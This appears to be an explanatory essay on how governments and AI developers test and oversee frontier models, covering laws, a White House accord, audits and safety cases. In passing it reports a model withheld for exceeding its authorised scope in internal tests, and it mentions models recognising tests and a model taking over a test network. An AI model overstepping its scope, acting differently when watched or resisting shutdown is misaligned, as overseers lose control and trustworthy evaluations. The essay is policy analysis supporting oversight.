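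Uplift trials are rare partly because they are slow and expensive, as the eight-week biology trial was. Time and expense are a weaker explanation for the rarity of controllability tests. One question in the New South Wales framework is whether a system can be shut down without resistance, and an agency can test that on its own system in an afternoon. A successful shutdown would not prove that the system will always shut down when instructed, but an agency should find out whether it can switch off a system before relying on it.

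Most provisions that name a test don't say what counts as passing, so a company could run the required test, get a terrible result and still comply. The results may also never reach anyone with the power to respond. The survey groups risk-assessment provisions separately, and fewer than a quarter of those require the organisation to share its findings with a named authority.

Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. Japan's government gets some of the same effect as a buyer, through procurement rules that require suppliers to have their systems tested before release and again after a major update. A supplier that refuses loses the contract, but the rules don't cover models the government doesn't buy.

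The survey covers published rules, not how they work in practice. One Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so a voluntary rule there may be stronger than it looks. The survey leaves out defence and national security, where governments may run tests they don't publish. Its categories come partly from the AI Act, which helps the EU score well. One of its authors works for The Future Society, which later co-signed the open letter on enforcement. These limitations do little to make the counts of uplift and controllability tests less striking.

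### State laws in the United States

American state laws mostly require developers to publish information or undergo an audit, rather than to test their models.

| Law | Test the model | Publish a safety framework | Report serious incidents | Have an outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Yes | No; a summary of training data | Yes | No general duty |
| California's SB 53 | As the developer's framework promises | Yes | Within 15 days | No |
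| New York's RAISE Act | As the developer's framework promises | Yes | Within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois' SB 315 | As the developer's framework promises | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Paypers (2026), a new state office called DIGIT will enforce it, and the testing centre at Binghamton University will help review the frameworks that companies submit. The centre's scientists may notice that a framework commits a company to a weak test and tell the state, but they would lack the access to run a better one before the model is released.

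A published framework is still useful. If a company says that it will test every model for cyberattack skills before release, outsiders can ask whether it did. But a company may avoid promises that someone might check. A framework that commits the company to "appropriate evaluations" is much harder to break than one that names the test, the budget and the score at which the company will delay a release.

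New York's penalties are small for companies of this size, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $3 million fine is 0.015% of that total. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million, 200 times as much. New York's law may work mainly through embarrassment, since a developer preparing to sell shares may care more about a public finding than about the fine.

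Illinois goes further by adding independent audits of safety compliance. The act takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits begin in 2028. An auditor could correctly report that a developer ran a test as its framework promised, even if the test was a poor one.

Two Californian bills addressed who may audit or certify AI. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with a state agency, and SB 813 would let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models. Under SB 813, a certificate would help a developer defend itself in some lawsuits. That would give developers a reason to seek testing without forcing them to, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

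### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for companies to arrange audits, but no law backs it. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers: controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board.

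Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves, Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise it. However, its text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

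After the meeting on 3 December, the White House announced deadlines for the auditors and the minimum standards, but its statement is less firm than those deadlines suggest. Each company "will aim to have" its board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, according to the statement as quoted by CNA. The companies also agreed to announce "a roadmap and timeline" for technical controls by 31 December, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. An auditor who starts work on 31 December may find some of the controls still at the planning stage.

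The statement says that auditors will "monitor model safety", but the accord gives them the narrower task of assessing "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is more an audit of the company's controls than a test of its models. The wording also doesn't specify who decides what the controls are intended to do, and for now the company decides.

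An auditor can certify facts even without an agreed standard. For example, OpenAI has a 30-minute rule for responding to severe alerts. An auditor could check the records and report that staff met the deadline for 37 of the 40 severe alerts in a three-month period. The auditor could also stage 100 fake break-ins and report that the monitor caught 88.

The auditor can't say from these numbers whether the company is safe enough. A monitor that is "operating as intended" at a company with a target of 80 would fail at a company with a target of 95, so two honest auditors could give opposite verdicts on identical systems. Until the companies agree on a standard, auditors would do better to publish what they measured and leave out the word "safe". Under the accord's fourth layer, however, their reports go to the board committee, with no promise that the public will see them.

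The minimum standards due on 31 January may help, but they would make the audits comparable only if all six companies shared one standard. The White House's term, "minimum internal standards", could mean one shared standard or six separate ones. Even if the standard is shared, the companies will have written it themselves.

### Developers' own decisions

Developers can act on a test result faster than any regulator, because they need neither permission nor proof of a legal breach. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision is good evidence that test results can stop the release of a commercially valuable product.

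OpenAI's decision is weaker evidence that developers will usually withhold a model because of test results. Outsiders don't know how often the model went beyond its scope, what rate OpenAI would have accepted, or whether another model with similar results went on sale. OpenAI had also just been through the Hugging Face attack and its aftermath, so an unsafe release would have been unusually damaging. OpenAI can reverse the decision when the pressure eases, without telling anyone which result persuaded it.

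A company can drop a threshold it has set for itself. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards when it released a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages severe risks. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful company stops while others continue, the most advanced models will come from companies that worry less about safety. But the condition releases companies from the promise when competition is closest, which is also when they are most tempted to cut corners. Suppose three companies with equally good models all adopt the rule, and all three models fail the same test. None has a significant lead, so none pauses, even though each would have been willing to stop if the others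 did.

A shared rule could solve this problem because no company would fall behind its competitors by obeying it, which is one of the better arguments for making tests compulsory.

### Should testing before release be compulsory?

Supporters of compulsory testing argue that under voluntary agreements, the model that most needs testing may be one that nobody outside the company sees. They also want testers to find serious problems before the public does, especially in models with public weights. Even a perfect test of Kimi K3 would have been little use after Moonshot had published the weights.

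Much of the dispute comes from treating two proposals as one. A law could require only that every powerful model be tested, or it could also forbid the release of any model that fails. Either law would need a competent tester with access to the models, but a ban would also need a threshold sound enough to justify blocking a release, and nobody has agreed on one.

Opponents argue that a queue at a government laboratory would delay useful products for people who need them, including defenders who use the same models to find weaknesses in their own software. Supporters can reply that testing can start before the product is finished. If an institute prepares its tasks in advance and gets early versions, it can do much of the work while the developer is still training the model. But an early version may differ from the final one, and good elicitation takes time with each new model, so a worthwhile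 test will still cause some delay.

Running the tests is cheap for a large developer. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run on Zero Energy, 40 runs on each of ten networks would cost about $67,000. Building the networks is harder, since AISI needed five months and outside help to build Zero Energy. The main cost is skilled people, and a law that suddenly required hundreds of tests would leave very few of them to work on each one. Small developers would also find the cost harder to bear. A law could exempt them by revenue, as New York does, but a small company can release a dangerous model too. A threshold based on capability would fit the risk better, although someone would have to measure the capability first.

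One objection to government testing is that a customer may hear "passed a government test" and conclude that a product is safe. A good response is to ban the word "passed" and require the tester to publish what it tried, how hard it tried and when the finding expires. That would help professional buyers but may do little for someone who sees only an advertisement.

**Immature methods.** Tests can contain broken tasks, models can recognise when they are being tested, and a new harness can greatly change a model's score. If a law made release depend on one benchmark, developers would have a reason to train for it, and the rule might be out of date before a court had interpreted it. National Law Review makes a related point about regulations that prescribe every technical safeguard. Supporters reply that waiting for mature methods could take years while companies release models anyway, and that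 testers improve their methods by testing.

This last objection is a strong argument against requiring models to pass a test, but a weak one against requiring developers to give testers access. A law can also treat a model's successes and failures in a test differently. If a model takes over a well-defended test network, the law could require stronger safeguards or a delayed release, but it shouldn't certify a model as safe because it failed to do so. Such a law would still need an appeal process, because a fault in the test can let a model succeed.

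Jurisdiction is another limit. Schwab and colleagues discuss Anton Leicht's argument that smaller powers can achieve more by governing how people use AI than by trying to regulate leading developers. A country without a large developer can require tests before a product enters its market, but a company may respond by selling elsewhere. Leaving the EU's large market would be expensive, but leaving Kenya's probably wouldn't be, so a Kenyan government that needed a test of how a model handles Kiswahili would do better to seek it jointly with other countries.

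### Safety cases

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe, showing which piece of evidence supports each step. Decision-makers can use one instead of a pass mark, which reduces the decision to one number. Engineers have long used safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. OpenAI put forward a proposal on safety cases for AI in September 2026.

Suppose a developer claims that ordinary criminals can't use its chatbot to plan a break-in. It might defend the claim in several ways:

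- The model can't do the task. Capability tests support this, but a failed test leaves room for better elicitation.
- The model can do it, but the filters stop it from helping. Safeguard tests support this.
- The filters sometimes fail, but monitoring catches the attacker in time. Staged attacks and records of real alerts support this.

Combining different kinds of evidence gives a much better estimate of risk, because each can make up for a weakness in another. If a filter randomly lets through 1% of attempts, an attacker who makes 300 will probably get past it. If monitoring closes the account after ten attempts, the attacker's chance of getting through falls to about 10%. The safeguard test alone would have made the risk seem too high, and evidence about monitoring alone would not have shown how often the filter fails.

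Writing the argument down also shows what is missing. The 10% figure holds only if the attacker has just one account. With 30 accounts and ten attempts on each, he is back to 300 attempts and a 95% chance of success. The developer therefore needs evidence that it can stop people from opening many accounts, which no test of the model would provide. A reviewer might also ask whether the 1% rate holds for a new kind of request, or whether one successful prompt would then work for everyone.

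A safety case can mislead too. The developer usually writes it, chooses the evidence and knows which conclusion it wants. A long document with many tests may look convincing even if its central assumption has no support. Reviewers should get the raw results as well as the argument, and some of them should try to disprove the argument. If they find a way to open 30 accounts in an afternoon, the developer has to fix that weakness or withdraw the claim, however well the model did in its tests.

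A case also needs someone to accept or reject it, and a rule for reopening it. The developer of this chatbot could commit to suspending the relevant feature if the filter's failure rate rose above 1%, if attackers were found to be sharing a working prompt, or if staff took more than an hour to close a flagged account. A regulator could enforce that commitment, and an auditor could check the conditions without deciding what "safe" means.
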